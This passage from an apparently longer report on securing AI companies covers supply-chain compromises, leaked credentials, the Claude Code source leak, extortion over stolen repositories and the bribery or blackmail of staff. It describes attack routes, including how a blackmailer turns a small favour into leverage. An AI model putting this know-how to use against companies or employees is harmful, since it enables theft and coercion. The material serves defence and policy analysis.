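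OpenAI is the only source for most of this. Its account is plausible, because the malware was built to collect credentials in bulk and a thief would normally come back for the code later. But two days is too early to be sure. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, also believed at that stage that it had replaced every exposed credential. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) describes how it had missed one, which a thief used on 14 May to start copying all of the company's repositories. Grafana's security team learned of the theft on 16 May, after the thief had published a ransom demand.

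That summer, three researchers from the security start-up Hacktron got further into OpenAI than the TanStack attackers apparently had. *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI's GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026) describes how they broke into the company's user forum through a flaw in its image-processing software. The software's developers had fixed the flaw about a year earlier, but the forum still ran the old version. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 helped them, finding a way around one of the forum's remaining protections on the day the model was released.

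The forum used the same login system as OpenAI's internal tools, and a mistake in its settings let the researchers take over an employee's account and open the company's internal GitHub. Sources told the Wall Street Journal that the code there included "OpenAI's algorithmic secrets". The researchers reported the problem, and OpenAI fixed it within 14 hours.

### Credentials left in public

Companies sometimes publish their own credentials by mistake, which can let attackers in without malware. In 2025, Wiz, a cloud security company, searched GitHub for secrets belonging to the firms on the Forbes AI 50, a list of leading private AI companies. Wiz's *Exposure Report* found working secrets from 65 percent of those with a presence on GitHub. One was a token that gave access to about 1,000 private models. Employees' keys for an experiment-tracking service also exposed the training data of many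 private models.

Most ordinary scanners check only a company's main repositories. Wiz also searched old versions of files, deleted copies of repositories, the logs of automated jobs and employees' personal projects. One company had leaked a secret even though it had no public repositories and only 14 members on GitHub. When Wiz tried to warn the companies, almost half of its messages failed to arrive or got no reply.

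Wiz sells security software and has a commercial interest in alarming results. The 65 percent also counts a company with one minor key the same as a company that exposed its models. Still, the security firm GitGuardian counted about 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, up from about 21 million the year before, according to SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets*. Secrets for AI services rose by 81 percent. GitGuardian also found that changes written with an AI assistant were twice as likely to contain a secret.

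The usual defence is secret scanning, in which software searches each change for strings that look like keys and blocks the change or raises an alarm. It misses types of key it doesn't recognise, and Wiz found that AI companies often used such types. It also doesn't cover employees' personal accounts unless the company includes them.

Even after a company notices that a key has leaked, an attacker can use it until someone cancels it. On 27 May 2026, LiteLLM, which makes a popular tool for connecting software to language models, accidentally published the master key to one of its internal systems. Its staff quickly noticed, overwrote the file and listed the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it. An attacker used it on 10 October, 136 days after the leak. The system held a GitHub token belonging to the owner of the company's account, which gave access to all of the company's repositories,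 according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026).

### The Claude Code leak

On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its assistant for programmers. Companies that keep their code private usually scramble it before shipping, so that customers can run the program but can't easily read its code. But version 2.1.88 included a source map, a debugging file that links the scrambled code back to the original. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), the file pointed to an archive on Anthropic's cloud storage with nearly 2,000 files and about 500,000 lines of code.

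A user named Chaofan Shou noticed the file and announced it on X. Anthropic withdrew the version, but by then people had made more than 40,000 copies on GitHub, according to *Inside Claude Code*. The company told reporters that this was "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". The release was Anthropic's second such mistake in a few days. Fortune (2026) had reported that the company left close to 3,000 files open to the public, including a draft announcement of an unreleased model.

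Anthropic asked GitHub to remove more than 8,000 repositories for breach of copyright. CPO Magazine's *Taking Stock of the Anthropic Source Code Leak* reports that the company then cut the request to one repository and 96 copies of it, after people complained that they had lost legitimate projects. Some people had already posted rewritten versions, which are harder to remove because copyright protects a program's text, not its ideas. Criminals also bought search advertisements that offered the leaked code but delivered malware.

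The leaked files showed how Anthropic turns a model into a working assistant, including how one copy of the model directs others, how the assistant stores memories between sessions and which actions need the user's permission. Readers found 44 switches for unreleased features, including one for a version of the assistant that stays on all the time. They also found programmers' comments describing ways to attack the product, which could help attackers as well as competitors. The files didn't include the code that trains Claude and apparently contained no model weights. Anthropic said they contained no customer data or credentials.

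Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued that most of Claude Code's practical ability comes from this surrounding software, and that a competent team could adapt the design to another company's model. He probably overstates the software's contribution, since it would do much less with a weak model. But the design is a deployment insight, and Anthropic can't make it secret again.

### Pinned and delayed packages

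A company can protect itself against attacks like TanStack's by pinning its packages. The project records the exact version of each package and a fingerprint of its contents, and installs a new version only when a programmer asks for it. A company can also refuse any version less than, say, three days old. Both measures work because outsiders tend to find malicious versions quickly. The attacker who entered LiteLLM's repositories in October later published a malicious version of its package, which stayed on PyPI for an hour and 44 minutes, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). A one-day delay would have kept out both that version and TanStack's.

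OpenAI had begun to introduce such a delay after an attack on another package in March. The company says the new settings would have blocked the TanStack download, but the two infected machines hadn't received them yet. Some tools now apply a delay by default. pnpm, a popular program for installing npm packages, has set a minimum package age since version 11, according to Reactiflux's *TMiR 2026-05* (2026).

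A delay gives little protection against malware that stays hidden for longer than the waiting period. It also holds back urgent security fixes, and OpenAI's forum shows how much harm an old version can do, so a company needs a quick way to make exceptions. Rules for packages often don't cover other software on a programmer's machine, such as Nx Console, the add-on that led to GitHub's loss. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advised organisations to turn off automatic updates for such add-ons in sensitive environments and to allow only approved tools.

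### Separate build machines

TanStack's maintainers might have stopped the attack at its source if the job that tested strangers' code had shared nothing with the job that published packages. Whoever wrote the testing job had tried to separate the two by giving the part that ran outside code read-only permission, but that permission didn't cover the cache, which both jobs used. The maintainers have since emptied their caches and removed the unsafe test. This kind of separation fails whenever two systems share something that nobody thought of as a connection, such as the login system shared by OpenAI's forum and its internal tools.

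Even a fully separate release machine has to install other people's packages, and any of them may be malicious. Grafana's build machines ran the TanStack malware at 19:21 on 11 May, about a minute after the first bad versions appeared.

### Credentials that expire

A stolen credential is less useful to an attacker if it stops working within hours. In three of these four cases, the attacker waited much longer than that.

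| Victim | Credential exposed | First known use | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| TanStack | 11 May, during a release | 11 May, in the same release | A few minutes at most |
| Grafana Labs | 11 May | 14 May | 60 hours |
| CrowdSec | 11 May at the earliest | 22 May | Up to 11 days |
| LiteLLM | 27 May | 10 October | 136 days |

A one-day limit would probably have stopped the last three. Grafana has since moved its automated jobs to short-lived credentials that give each job only the access it needs. But TanStack's token was already short-lived, and malware running on the right machine at the right moment can use such a token immediately.

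Attackers can also turn brief access into lasting access. Between 10 and 12 November 2026, someone used 4,833 stolen accounts to plant malicious code in 8,093 GitHub repositories and collect credentials, including keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. The Russian-language report *Атака вышла за пределы GitHub* (2026) explains that the malicious script tried to create new keys in victims' cloud accounts, so an intruder could still have access after the stolen credentials expired. The attackers then restored the repositories, in some cases after about 50 seconds, so anyone who checked the files later would see nothing unusual.

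### Checks before a release

A simple check should catch a mistake like Anthropic's. Before publication, a program lists every file in the finished package, compares the list with the files that should be there, and stops the release if it finds anything extra, such as a source map. The check has to examine the finished package because the packaging step can add files that nobody intended to ship.

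The same check does much less against a deliberate attack. On 11 May, TanStack's normal publishing step never ran because the tests had failed, and the malware published its packages without that step. A check built into it would not have run either. Approval by a person, outside the build machine, is harder to avoid, and npm can now hold a package back until a maintainer approves it.

LiteLLM had such a rule. An engineer started each release, and a special account tied to a physical device in the office had to approve it. In the week of the attack, the company relaxed the rule so it could publish more often, allowing any engineer to start a release and any other to approve it. The attacker had already stolen tokens from two engineers, and used one to start the malicious release and the other to approve it.

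## Demands for payment over stolen code

A thief who has copied a company's code can use it, sell it, or demand payment to keep it private. Demanding payment takes far less skill than training a model with the code. In 2026, criminals tried to extort several companies over stolen data, often within days of the supply-chain attacks that gave them access.

### How a demand works

Thieves usually copy the code before they make contact, because a company that knows about them will cut off their access. According to Grafana Labs' timeline, thieves began copying its code at 13:28 UTC on 14 May, and their demand appeared about 31 hours later. The security team noticed it 11.5 hours after that.

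The thieves then have to prove they hold the code. They might publish a list of repository names or send the company a few files. The names are weak evidence because they also appear in error messages and old documents. The files are more convincing, since the company can compare them with its own copies in minutes.

The thieves then set a price and a deadline, often a week or less. A short deadline forces the company to decide before it knows what they took. This probably helps the thieves, because a company that is still guessing tends to fear the worst.

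The thieves threaten to publish the code or sell it. Anyone can use published code, but the owner at least knows that it has leaked. A private sale may do more harm, because the buyer probably has a use for the code and the owner may never learn of the sale.

TeamPCP offered to sell GitHub's internal code for at least $50,000. It promised to destroy its own copy after one sale and to publish everything if nobody bought it. The group wrote, "As always, this is not a ransom" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2026). But under those terms the code stays unpublished only if the owner or someone else buys it, so the offer puts much the same pressure on the owner as a ransom note.

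In February 2022, a group called Lapsus$ broke into the chip maker Nvidia and said it had taken a terabyte of data. Besides money, it wanted Nvidia to remove a limit that made some graphics cards worse at mining cryptocurrency, and then to publish its graphics drivers as open-source software. Nvidia didn't give in by the deadline, and Lapsus$ released about 20 gigabytes, including code for DLSS, Nvidia's AI software for improving game graphics. The files also included two old certificates for signing software, which other criminals soon used to make malware look like Nvidia software.

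### Ransomware that locks model files

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that nobody can read them without a key, which the attacker sells. In July 2026, the cloud security company Sysdig described ENCFORGE, ransomware built to attack AI projects. According to *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026), it looks for about 180 types of file, including saved models, training datasets and the indexes that AI applications search. In the ransom note, the attacker threatens to delete the key unless the victim makes contact within seven days.

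Clark's team found no sign that the attacker had copied any data, and the program cannot send files out. A company with a recent offline copy of its models can therefore restore them and ignore the ransom note. For this reason, Help Net Security's *JadePuffer returns with ransomware built to target AI models and infrastructure* repeats Clark's advice to keep such copies.

Clark of Sysdig estimates that rebuilding a model without a backup costs a company between $75,000 and $500,000 in computing and engineers' time. Sysdig sells tools that detect such attacks, so it benefits from an alarming figure. The estimate is for a business's adapted version of an existing model. Training Olmo 3 from scratch cost about $2.75 million, so a laboratory that lost its only copy of a large model could lose much more.

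A company that pays a thief who copied its code gets only a promise that the thief won't use or release it, and can't check whether the thief keeps that promise. Backups don't help, because the company still has its code. A victim of ENCFORGE who pays, by contrast, gets a decryption key and can test within minutes whether it works.

### The Mistral repositories

Mistral was among the firms that the TanStack attack reached. According to Mistral AI's security notice, *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026), the malware affected one developer's device and led to the release of infected versions of packages that customers use to connect to Mistral's models. Mistral found "no impact on Mistral global infrastructure" and closed the investigation on 14 May. The notice is about the packages and doesn't mention stolen repositories.

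Within days of the attack, TeamPCP advertised nearly 450 Mistral repositories on a criminal forum for $25,000. It said the price was negotiable, offered to sell to only one buyer, and threatened to publish the files for free if nobody bought them within a week. TechRadar reports that the group also invited Mistral to buy them. The group promised to delete the files if Mistral paid, according to CNews' *Хакеры взломали и украли коды двух крупных разработчиков ИИ* (2026).

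Hackread noted that the advertisement listed 24 archive names but offered no files to download. Some names suggested code for running and fine-tuning models. Others suggested work for customers, and one, "pfizer-rfp-2025", looked like a bid for a contract with the drug company Pfizer.

Mistral denied that the thieves had reached its core repositories and said that its hosted services, user data and research environments were safe. According to Clubic's *Des hackers affirment détenir 450 dépôts privés de Mistral AI*, its spokesperson said that a sample supplied by the attackers contained code for managing customers, subscriptions and billing. That fits Mistral's account better than TeamPCP's, although a seller might hold back its best material. TeamPCP wanted a high price and Mistral wanted customers to stay calm, so both had reason to slant their accounts.

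It isn't publicly clear whether anyone paid or whether TeamPCP carried out its threat. A new advertisement titled "Selling mistral.ai Source Code" appeared on 17 September, according to *Mistral AI dément un piratage de son code source* (Baba Aissa, 2026), which also reports that Mistral denied any intrusion into its systems. Some of the repository names matched those offered in May, as Amir (2026) pointed out in *Mistral denies a fresh security breach*.

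A resale of the May files is the most likely explanation. Repositories contain a dated history of changes, so Mistral could test this by looking for changes made after 12 May. A seller can forge dates, but Mistral could compare the changes with its own records.

On 26 August, police in Perth arrested two men, aged 21 and 23, whom they accuse of belonging to TeamPCP. They seized about 100 terabytes of data from one address, according to ramimac.me's transcript of the police press conference, *AFP, FBI, and WAPF Joint Announcement* (2026). Neither man had been convicted at that point. If the September files were the ones stolen in May, somebody else probably had a copy, and paying or arresting the original thieves would not have recovered it.

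### Grafana Labs and Mercor

Grafana Labs refused to pay, which it called "a heavy decision". The Next Web's *Grafana Labs refuses ransom after hackers steal already-open-source code* treated the threat as empty because most of the company's code is open source. Grafana's own, more careful review found that the stolen repositories included private ones with internal tools and some features of its paid cloud service, along with business contacts' names and email addresses.

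Grafana still had to do extensive recovery work. It stopped all non-critical code changes on 18 May and began to lift the freeze on 26 May. Its engineers scanned 1,200 repositories for tampering, reviewed thousands of changes and audited 280 applications connected to its GitHub account. Paying would have saved almost none of this work, since the company would still have needed to know whether the intruders had altered anything.

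Mercor, a start-up that recruits experts to produce training data for AI companies, confirmed in the spring of 2026 that an attack on LiteLLM had affected it. Lapsus$ then claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of data, including source code and database records, and published samples that seemed to include internal messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that Mercor did not answer specific questions about the group's claims. A group using the Lapsus$ name also tried to sell the data, according to GRC Report's *Meta Hits Pause on Mercor as Breach Sends a Chill*.

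TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026) reports that Meta, a Mercor customer, paused its work with the company within days. OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026) reports that by late April, Mercor faced at least seven class-action lawsuits over workers' personal information, including biometric data. These losses resulted from the break-in itself, so secretly paying Lapsus$ might not have prevented them. A company deciding whether to pay should count only the further harm that publication or sale would cause.

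### Employees who hold code hostage

The person demanding payment may work for the targeted company. North Korea places skilled programmers in remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities, mainly to earn money for the state. The FBI warned in *North Korean IT Workers Conducting Data Extortion* (January 2025) that some of these workers, once discovered, had held their employers' code and data for ransom, and in some cases had published the code.

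Employees who hid their identities had copied their employers' repositories to their own GitHub profiles and personal cloud accounts. The FBI noted that many honest programmers do the same, so a company that sees such a copy may not suspect theft. The company may learn who the employee is only long after the code was taken. The FBI recommends checking identities during hiring and throughout employment, and giving each worker only the access the job requires.

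### When paying makes sense

A company that receives a demand has to compare refusing with paying. It has to consider how much it would lose if the code got out, and how likely that is under each choice. Paying adds the sum demanded and the harm of being known to pay, which includes further demands from criminals who now expect money.

If the company refuses, its expected cost is q0 × L. If it pays, its expected cost is q1 × L + D + F. Paying is cheaper only if

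(q0 − q1) × L > D + F

Suppose, for illustration, that L is $2 million, q0 is 0.9, q1 is 0.6, F is $200,000 and the thief demands $500,000. Paying would reduce the expected loss by 0.3 × $2 million, or $600,000, but would cost $700,000 including F, so the company should refuse. It should pay the thief no more than $400,000.

| Change to the example | Expected loss avoided | Cost of paying | Cheaper choice |
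|---|---|---|---|
| None | $600,000 | $700,000 | Refuse |
| Thief is more reliable (q1 = 0.5) | $800,000 | $700,000 | Pay |
| Company has halved its possible loss (L = $1 million) | $300,000 | $700,000 | Refuse |
| Thief asks for $25,000 | $600,000 | $225,000 | Pay |
| Thief asks for $25,000 but is less reliable (q1 = 0.8) | $200,000 | $225,000 | Refuse |

The answer depends heavily on q1. In the original example, it changes once q1 falls below 0.55, and no company can estimate q1 that precisely. At the $25,000 that TeamPCP asked for Mistral's code, F is most of the cost of paying, so the price matters less than one might expect.

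The chance of release stays high after payment because nobody can check that a thief has deleted every copy of a file. A log or video of one copy being destroyed doesn't show that no others exist. Several groups may also hold the same files, and all of them would have to keep the promise that one made. After its first offer of GitHub's code, TeamPCP joined with Lapsus$ to sell the code for $95,000, according to The Hacker News. Security researcher Rami McCarthy reports in *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (ramimac.me, 2026) that TeamPCP passes access on to Lapsus$, ShinyHunters and a ransomware crew.

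The formula accounts for whether the code is released but not when. A release next year usually does less harm than one next week, because rivals will have found some of the methods by then. A payment that only delays release therefore still has some value.

### Whether thieves keep their word

Thieves have broken promises to delete stolen data many times. In 2020, Coveware, a firm that negotiates with extortionists for their victims, reported that one ransomware group had demanded more money over the same data within weeks of being paid. It also reported that two other groups had published the data of companies that had paid, and that a fourth had shown fake files as proof of deletion.

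When police took over the servers of the ransomware group LockBit in February 2024, Britain's National Crime Agency found data there from victims who had paid. The same year, the American payments processor Change Healthcare paid $22 million to one group, and a second group then threatened to publish the data. PowerSchool, whose software stores school records, paid after a theft in December 2024 and received a video that supposedly showed the thief deleting the files. In May 2025, somebody used the stolen records to demand money from individual school districts.

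Some thieves seem to keep quiet after being paid. Two men who stole data on 57 million Uber customers and drivers in 2016 accepted $100,000 and signed confidentiality agreements, and the data doesn't appear to have surfaced. They had found the key to Uber's data in its private code on GitHub.

These cases can't give a value for q1. Promises that thieves keep usually leave no public trace, so the published record probably makes thieves look less reliable than they are. Most of the cases also involve personal data, which a thief can use against each person or school it describes. Code has one owner, so a second round of demands is less attractive and a quiet sale is more attractive. The cases are good evidence that q1 is well above zero, but nobody has reliable figures for stolen source code.

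A criminal group that expects to extort many more companies has a reason to honour its deals, because victims will stop paying a group known to cheat. That reason is weaker when members can start again under a new name. It was weaker still for TeamPCP, which wrote in its offer of GitHub's code that "our retirement is soon".

### What the thief knows

Economists have modelled ransom as a bargain in which criminal and victim value the same goods differently. According to *Economic Analysis of Ransomware* (2017), if the criminal can make one final offer, the ransom can come very close to what the victim thinks the data is worth. In experiments, though, people often reject offers that seem unfair even when accepting would leave them better off, so the paper suggests that criminals would do better to ask for slightly less.

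Thieves rarely know what the victim's data is worth, and *Dynamics of targeted ransomware negotiation* (2021) finds that a model must include this uncertainty to reproduce how real criminals behave. *Ransomware Negotiation* (2025) models attacks that combine locked files with the threat of a leak. Attackers in this model demand and earn less when they are unsure how much a victim values its data.

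This suggests that a company should be careful about what it reveals. If its lawyers ask anxiously about one repository, the thief is likely to raise the price for it. A document in the stolen files that estimates the code's value would help the thief even more. The models deal mostly with ransomware in general and give too little weight to a code thief's option of selling to someone else, which leaves the thief little reason to accept less than another buyer would pay.

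TeamPCP's prices suggest that this floor was low. The group asked $25,000 for about five gigabytes of an AI company's code, less than a month's pay for many of the people who write such code. Buyers may have doubted that the files were valuable or even real. They may also have expected the group to publish the files anyway, so that they could get them for free by waiting.

### The law on paying

The FBI advises victims not to pay. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Grafana Labs Confirms Hackers Stole Source Code*, Grafana quoted the FBI's view that payment "doesn't guarantee you or your organization will get any data back" and encourages others to commit the same crime. The first point was written for victims whose files are locked. A company whose code was copied still has it, but payment doesn't guarantee that the thieves will keep it private. The FBI has also acknowledged that executives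 will consider every option, and it asks victims to report an attack whether or not they pay.

No general law in the United States forbids a private company from paying a ransom for stolen code. The main legal risk comes from sanctions. American companies may not send money to people or countries that the Treasury Department has blocked, and the department can fine a company even if it didn't know who was receiving the payment. The fine can reach several hundred thousand dollars or twice the payment, whichever is higher. The Treasury said in 2021 that it would treat a prompt report to the police as an important reason for leniency.

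A company rarely knows who is behind a forum name, so it should include the risk of violating sanctions in the cost of paying. If a payment of $500,000 carried a one in ten chance of a $1 million fine, the expected cost would rise by $100,000. A payment to a North Korean worker would almost certainly be a violation, because US sanctions prohibit nearly any payment to the North Korean government.

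Concealing a payment can carry greater legal risk than making it. Joe Sullivan, then Uber's security chief, treated the company's 2016 payment to hackers as a reward for reporting a security flaw, and Uber didn't disclose the theft for about a year. In 2022 a jury convicted him of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a crime.

Britain doesn't generally ban private companies from paying either. Its sanctions rules work in a similar way, and since 2022 the authorities have been able to fine a company even if it had no reason to suspect a breach. Paying a terrorist group is a crime. In July 2025 the government said it planned to ban ransom payments by public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, such as hospitals and power companies. Other businesses, including most AI companies, could still pay but would have to notify the government first.

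### The case for paying

Companies have the best reason to pay when a release would harm people who had no part in the decision. Instructure, which makes the Canvas teaching platform, reached an agreement with the group ShinyHunters in May 2026 after two break-ins. The stolen data included personal information about students and staff, who could not change their names and histories after a leak. Instructure received what it called "shred logs" as evidence that the thieves had destroyed the data. The Next Web reported unconfirmed estimates that the payment was about $10 million. Instructure may have been naive to trust the logs, but even a modest reduction in the risk to so many people could justify the payment.

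For source code, the argument for paying depends on the size of the loss, L. Suppose a laboratory's repositories contain an unpublished training method that would cost it $500 million if a competitor learned it. A payment that reduced the chance of release by one percentage point would be worth $5 million, about seven times the cost of paying in the original example, so the laboratory wouldn't need to trust the thief much. It could also hope that payment would delay the release until the method was out of date.

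This argument makes a blanket refusal to pay harder to defend for the most valuable secrets. But the thief's temptation to cheat grows with L. A method worth $500 million to its owner may also be worth a great deal to a competitor or a state, and the thief can take the laboratory's money and then secretly sell the method to one of them. Paying promptly would also confirm that the files were valuable. So the reduction of one percentage point may not exist. F would rise too, because other criminals would learn that the laboratory had secrets worth stealing and would pay for them.

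Nearly all the repositories in a typical theft contain only ordinary product code, internal tools and experiments. Refusing to pay for these looks right unless the demand is tiny, and other criminals can learn from even a small payment that the company pays. A company can negotiate without intending to pay. Negotiating may give it a few days to replace passwords and warn customers, and the thieves may send samples that show what they took.

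### Reducing the loss in advance

A company can lower L long before anyone makes a demand. The quickest way to make stolen code less dangerous is to replace every credential in it, which is easier if the company keeps an up-to-date list of where its credentials are. Grafana lost its repositories through the one credential it missed. Signing certificates also need to be replaced, as Nvidia found.

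The code should also be safe for strangers to read. The cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captured the whole system except the key. Software that follows this principle doesn't rely on attackers' ignorance of how it works. Grafana's customers were in a fairly good position because outsiders had been reading most of its code for years. If programmers' comments about unfixed flaws would embarrass or endanger a company, it has a reason to fix those flaws now.

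Repositories also accumulate material that doesn't belong in them, such as contract bids and customers' contact details. Moving it elsewhere makes a theft less harmful and gives the thief less to threaten to release. The thief could still threaten to release algorithmic insights, such as a training method, which a company can't replace as it would a password.

The company should also agree on a decision rule before anyone threatens it. The rule might be that the company never pays for product code, that only the board can approve payment for anything else, and that lawyers must check for sanctions first. The company should decide in advance who will contact the police and who will speak to customers, because a one-week deadline may include a weekend. Grafana's team learned of its demand on a Saturday.

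The same plan should include the estimate of L for each group of repositories, but the company should store the plan outside the repositories. A company may want to publish a statement that it will not pay for stolen code, since thieves who believe it have less reason to attack. It should keep its estimates and any exceptions secret, because a thief who reads them will know what to ask for.

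## Bribery and blackmail of individual staff

The groups that extorted Grafana Labs and Mercor already held the data they threatened to release. An attacker who can't break in may instead pay or threaten an employee. The employee's login passes the checks that stop an intruder, and the employee can explain things that aren't written in any file.

### Ways to reach a person

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list seven routes that work through people. In one, a former employee takes knowledge to a new job. The other six mostly target people who still have access.

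Bribery can be grouped with willing cooperation, because some insiders help out of conviction or resentment, or as a favour to a friend. Ana Montes, a US defence intelligence analyst, spied for Cuba because of her political views. Bribes can be small. Wenheng Zhao, a US Navy sailor, sold military information to a Chinese intelligence officer for just under $15,000, and a judge sentenced him to 27 months in prison in 2024.

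An extortionist threatens physical, legal or financial harm, sometimes to the target's relatives. An agent may instead start a romantic relationship with someone who has access to the code, and may keep it going for years. Leading AI researchers are easy to find because they are a small community and meet at the same few conferences.

An attacker can also plant its own candidate by training someone and building up a strong CV for them before they apply. North Korea does a quicker version of this with its remote programmers. The attacker can instead put pressure on the whole organisation by investing in it or funding its research, and later using the money to force access. A start-up with three months of cash left would find it hard to refuse to show its largest investor the code.

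Elicitation requires no deliberate wrongdoing by the employee. For example, a stranger at a conference dinner might remark that nobody has made a certain training method work at scale, and a researcher who knows better might correct him. Researchers are used to discussing their work openly and may not know which details their employer regards as secret. Some insights fit in a sentence, so one such correction could reveal a secret.

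### How a small favour becomes a trap

Many people have no secret that they would betray an employer to hide. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe how blackmailers create one. The blackmailer persuades someone to do something slightly improper and pretends that it hardly matters. Later the blackmailer explains that it was serious and perhaps illegal, and threatens to report it unless the person keeps helping.

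Suppose a consultancy pays an engineer at an AI company $400 for an hour's call about trends in computer chips. It then offers her $1,500 for a note comparing two published training methods, and asks which one her own team prefers. Her one-sentence answer may reveal a trade secret, and the consultancy now has her note, her bank details and a record of the payment. If it threatens to expose her and she sends a file to prevent that, it will have much stronger evidence against her.

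Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, began in a similar way with an engineer at GE Aviation, which makes jet engines. In 2017 a Chinese university invited the engineer to give a talk, paid his travel costs and gave him $3,500. Xu later asked him for technical information and a list of the files on his work laptop. By then the FBI had found out about the trip and persuaded the engineer to cooperate. Police arrested Xu when he travelled to Belgium in 2018 to meet the engineer, and a US court sentenced him to 20 years in prison in 2022.

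An employee who wants to stop doing favours for a blackmailer has to admit to the first one. She will probably lose her job and may be prosecuted. If she is on a common type of US work visa, she then usually has 60 days to find another employer or leave the country. The blackmailer would lose a source by exposing her, so the threat may be partly a bluff, but she can't test it without risking exposure.

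Harsh penalties discourage staff from doing a first favour for an outsider, but they also keep a victim from confessing to it. In the 1950s, Soviet agents photographed John Vassall, a clerk at the British embassy in Moscow, having sex with men, which was then a crime in Britain. He passed secrets to them for about seven years and went to prison in 1962. The blackmail depended on that law, which made it dangerous for him to ask British officials for help.

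### What criminals offer

In July 2025, someone claiming to represent the ransomware group Medusa contacted Joe Tidy, the BBC's cyber correspondent. Tidy's article *You'll never need to work again* describes how the stranger offered him 15 percent of any ransom in return for access to his work computer, then raised the offer to 25 percent. The group hoped to set the ransom at one percent of the BBC's revenue of about £5.9 billion, so his share would have been nearly £15 million.

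The criminals offered only half a bitcoin, about $55,000, in advance, so Tidy would have had to trust them for almost all of the promised money. The stranger also asked him to run a command on his work laptop and report the result. When Tidy stalled, the criminals sent login requests to his phone every minute or so, hoping he would approve one by mistake. He called the security team, which disconnected him from the BBC's systems. The criminals apologised, repeated the offer and, after a few days without a reply, disappeared.

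Tidy's contact had sent him a link to Medusa's recruitment page on a criminal forum. Other groups have advertised openly. In 2022 Lapsus$ posted a message asking employees of telephone and software companies to sell remote access to their employers' networks. The security firm NCC Group reported in its review of December 2025 that ransomware groups were offering insiders large commissions and anonymity.

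Some insiders accept far less. Shortly before Tidy received his message, Brazilian police arrested an IT worker accused of selling his login. Police said the sale led to losses of about $100 million at a bank, and that he had received 15,000 reais, roughly $2,700.

The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase lost customer data in a similar way. According to the company's *Protecting Our Customers* (2025), criminals bribed a group of overseas support agents to copy it. SecurityWeek reported that the criminals contacted Coinbase on 11 May with data on less than one percent of its monthly users. They demanded $20 million not to publish it. Coinbase refused within days and offered the same sum as a reward for information leading to the criminals' arrest and conviction. Bloomberg's *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack* (2025) reports that Coinbase's chief executive said in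 December that police in India had arrested a former support agent.

Coinbase expected the theft to cost it between $180 million and $400 million, nine to twenty times the ransom, according to Fortune (2025). The estimate included repaying customers whom criminals had already tricked, so paying the ransom would not have avoided all of it. The bribes probably cost the criminals very little by comparison, because the agents were support staff whose jobs gave them wide access.

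An employee can also stop a bribery attempt by reporting it. In 2020 a Russian man, Egor Kriuchkov, offered a Tesla employee in Nevada $500,000, and later $1 million, to install malicious software on the company's network. The employee told Tesla, which told the FBI, and he recorded later meetings with Kriuchkov for investigators. Kriuchkov pleaded guilty and spent about ten months in custody.

### The evidence from AI companies

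In October 2026, US authorities arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at OpenAI. They charged him with using a device to intercept conversations, according to the Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Prosecutors say he hid a recorder, built from a $24 part, behind the television in a conference room that executives used. He has pleaded not guilty.

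By late November, prosecutors said they had found dozens of recordings of OpenAI's September meetings on the engineer's computer, many of which covered possible trade secrets. They also alleged that he had frequent contact with people linked to the Saudi government, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says*. Prosecutors also say a Saudi official paid for one-way tickets for the engineer's family, Kanchwala reports in *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Office Allegedly Had Saudi Backing*.

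Alfozan denies stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia, and his lawyer says he has no covert ties to its government. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI said in October that it had no sign he had improperly accessed or taken source code. A judge later released him, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reports that federal prosecutors want him back in custody.

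Even if the allegations are true, they describe a man helping a foreign government, and the reports mention no threat against him. There appears to be no public case of anyone blackmailing an AI researcher for code. Lohn (2026) told a US congressional commission in April that the Chinese Communist Party had "tempted or coerced" AI researchers to China, but that statement concerns recruiting people to move there. The risk of blackmail for code is therefore an inference from espionage and crime in other fields. Even in espionage, Katherine Herbig's studies of Americans who spied after 1947 found that coercion was rarely the motive and that money was a much more common one.

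Successful blackmail would normally stay secret because neither side wants it known, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen. It is still a reason to plan for bribes first.

### Making it safe to report

RAND recommends that even companies guarding only against a lone professional hacker let staff report security concerns without fear of reprisal. This protects an employee who reports a colleague or a bribe she refused. But a blackmail victim has to report herself, so she needs a broader promise of protection.

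The reporting scheme in American aviation is a partial model. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or a suspended licence. But the scheme excludes deliberate and criminal acts, and someone trapped by a blackmailer has usually done at least one thing that looks deliberate.

An AI company could promise not to dismiss or sue anyone who reports an improper favour before handing over anything sensitive, provided they give up the money. A few people might abuse this by taking a payment and confessing when they became nervous, but learning about an attacker early seems worth that risk. The company can't promise that prosecutors won't act, but it can pay for an independent lawyer to speak to them on the employee's behalf.

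Victims also need help with the threat itself. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes clear procedures for AI staff to report threats to government agencies, and special protection for the few people who could undermine important systems alone. Suspending the employee's access on full pay would also make it less useful to keep pressing her, as it did for Tidy, but it wouldn't stop an attacker who wants information she remembers. If the threat is against her parents in another country, neither her employer nor the American police can do much to protect them.

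### Rules on travel and outside interests

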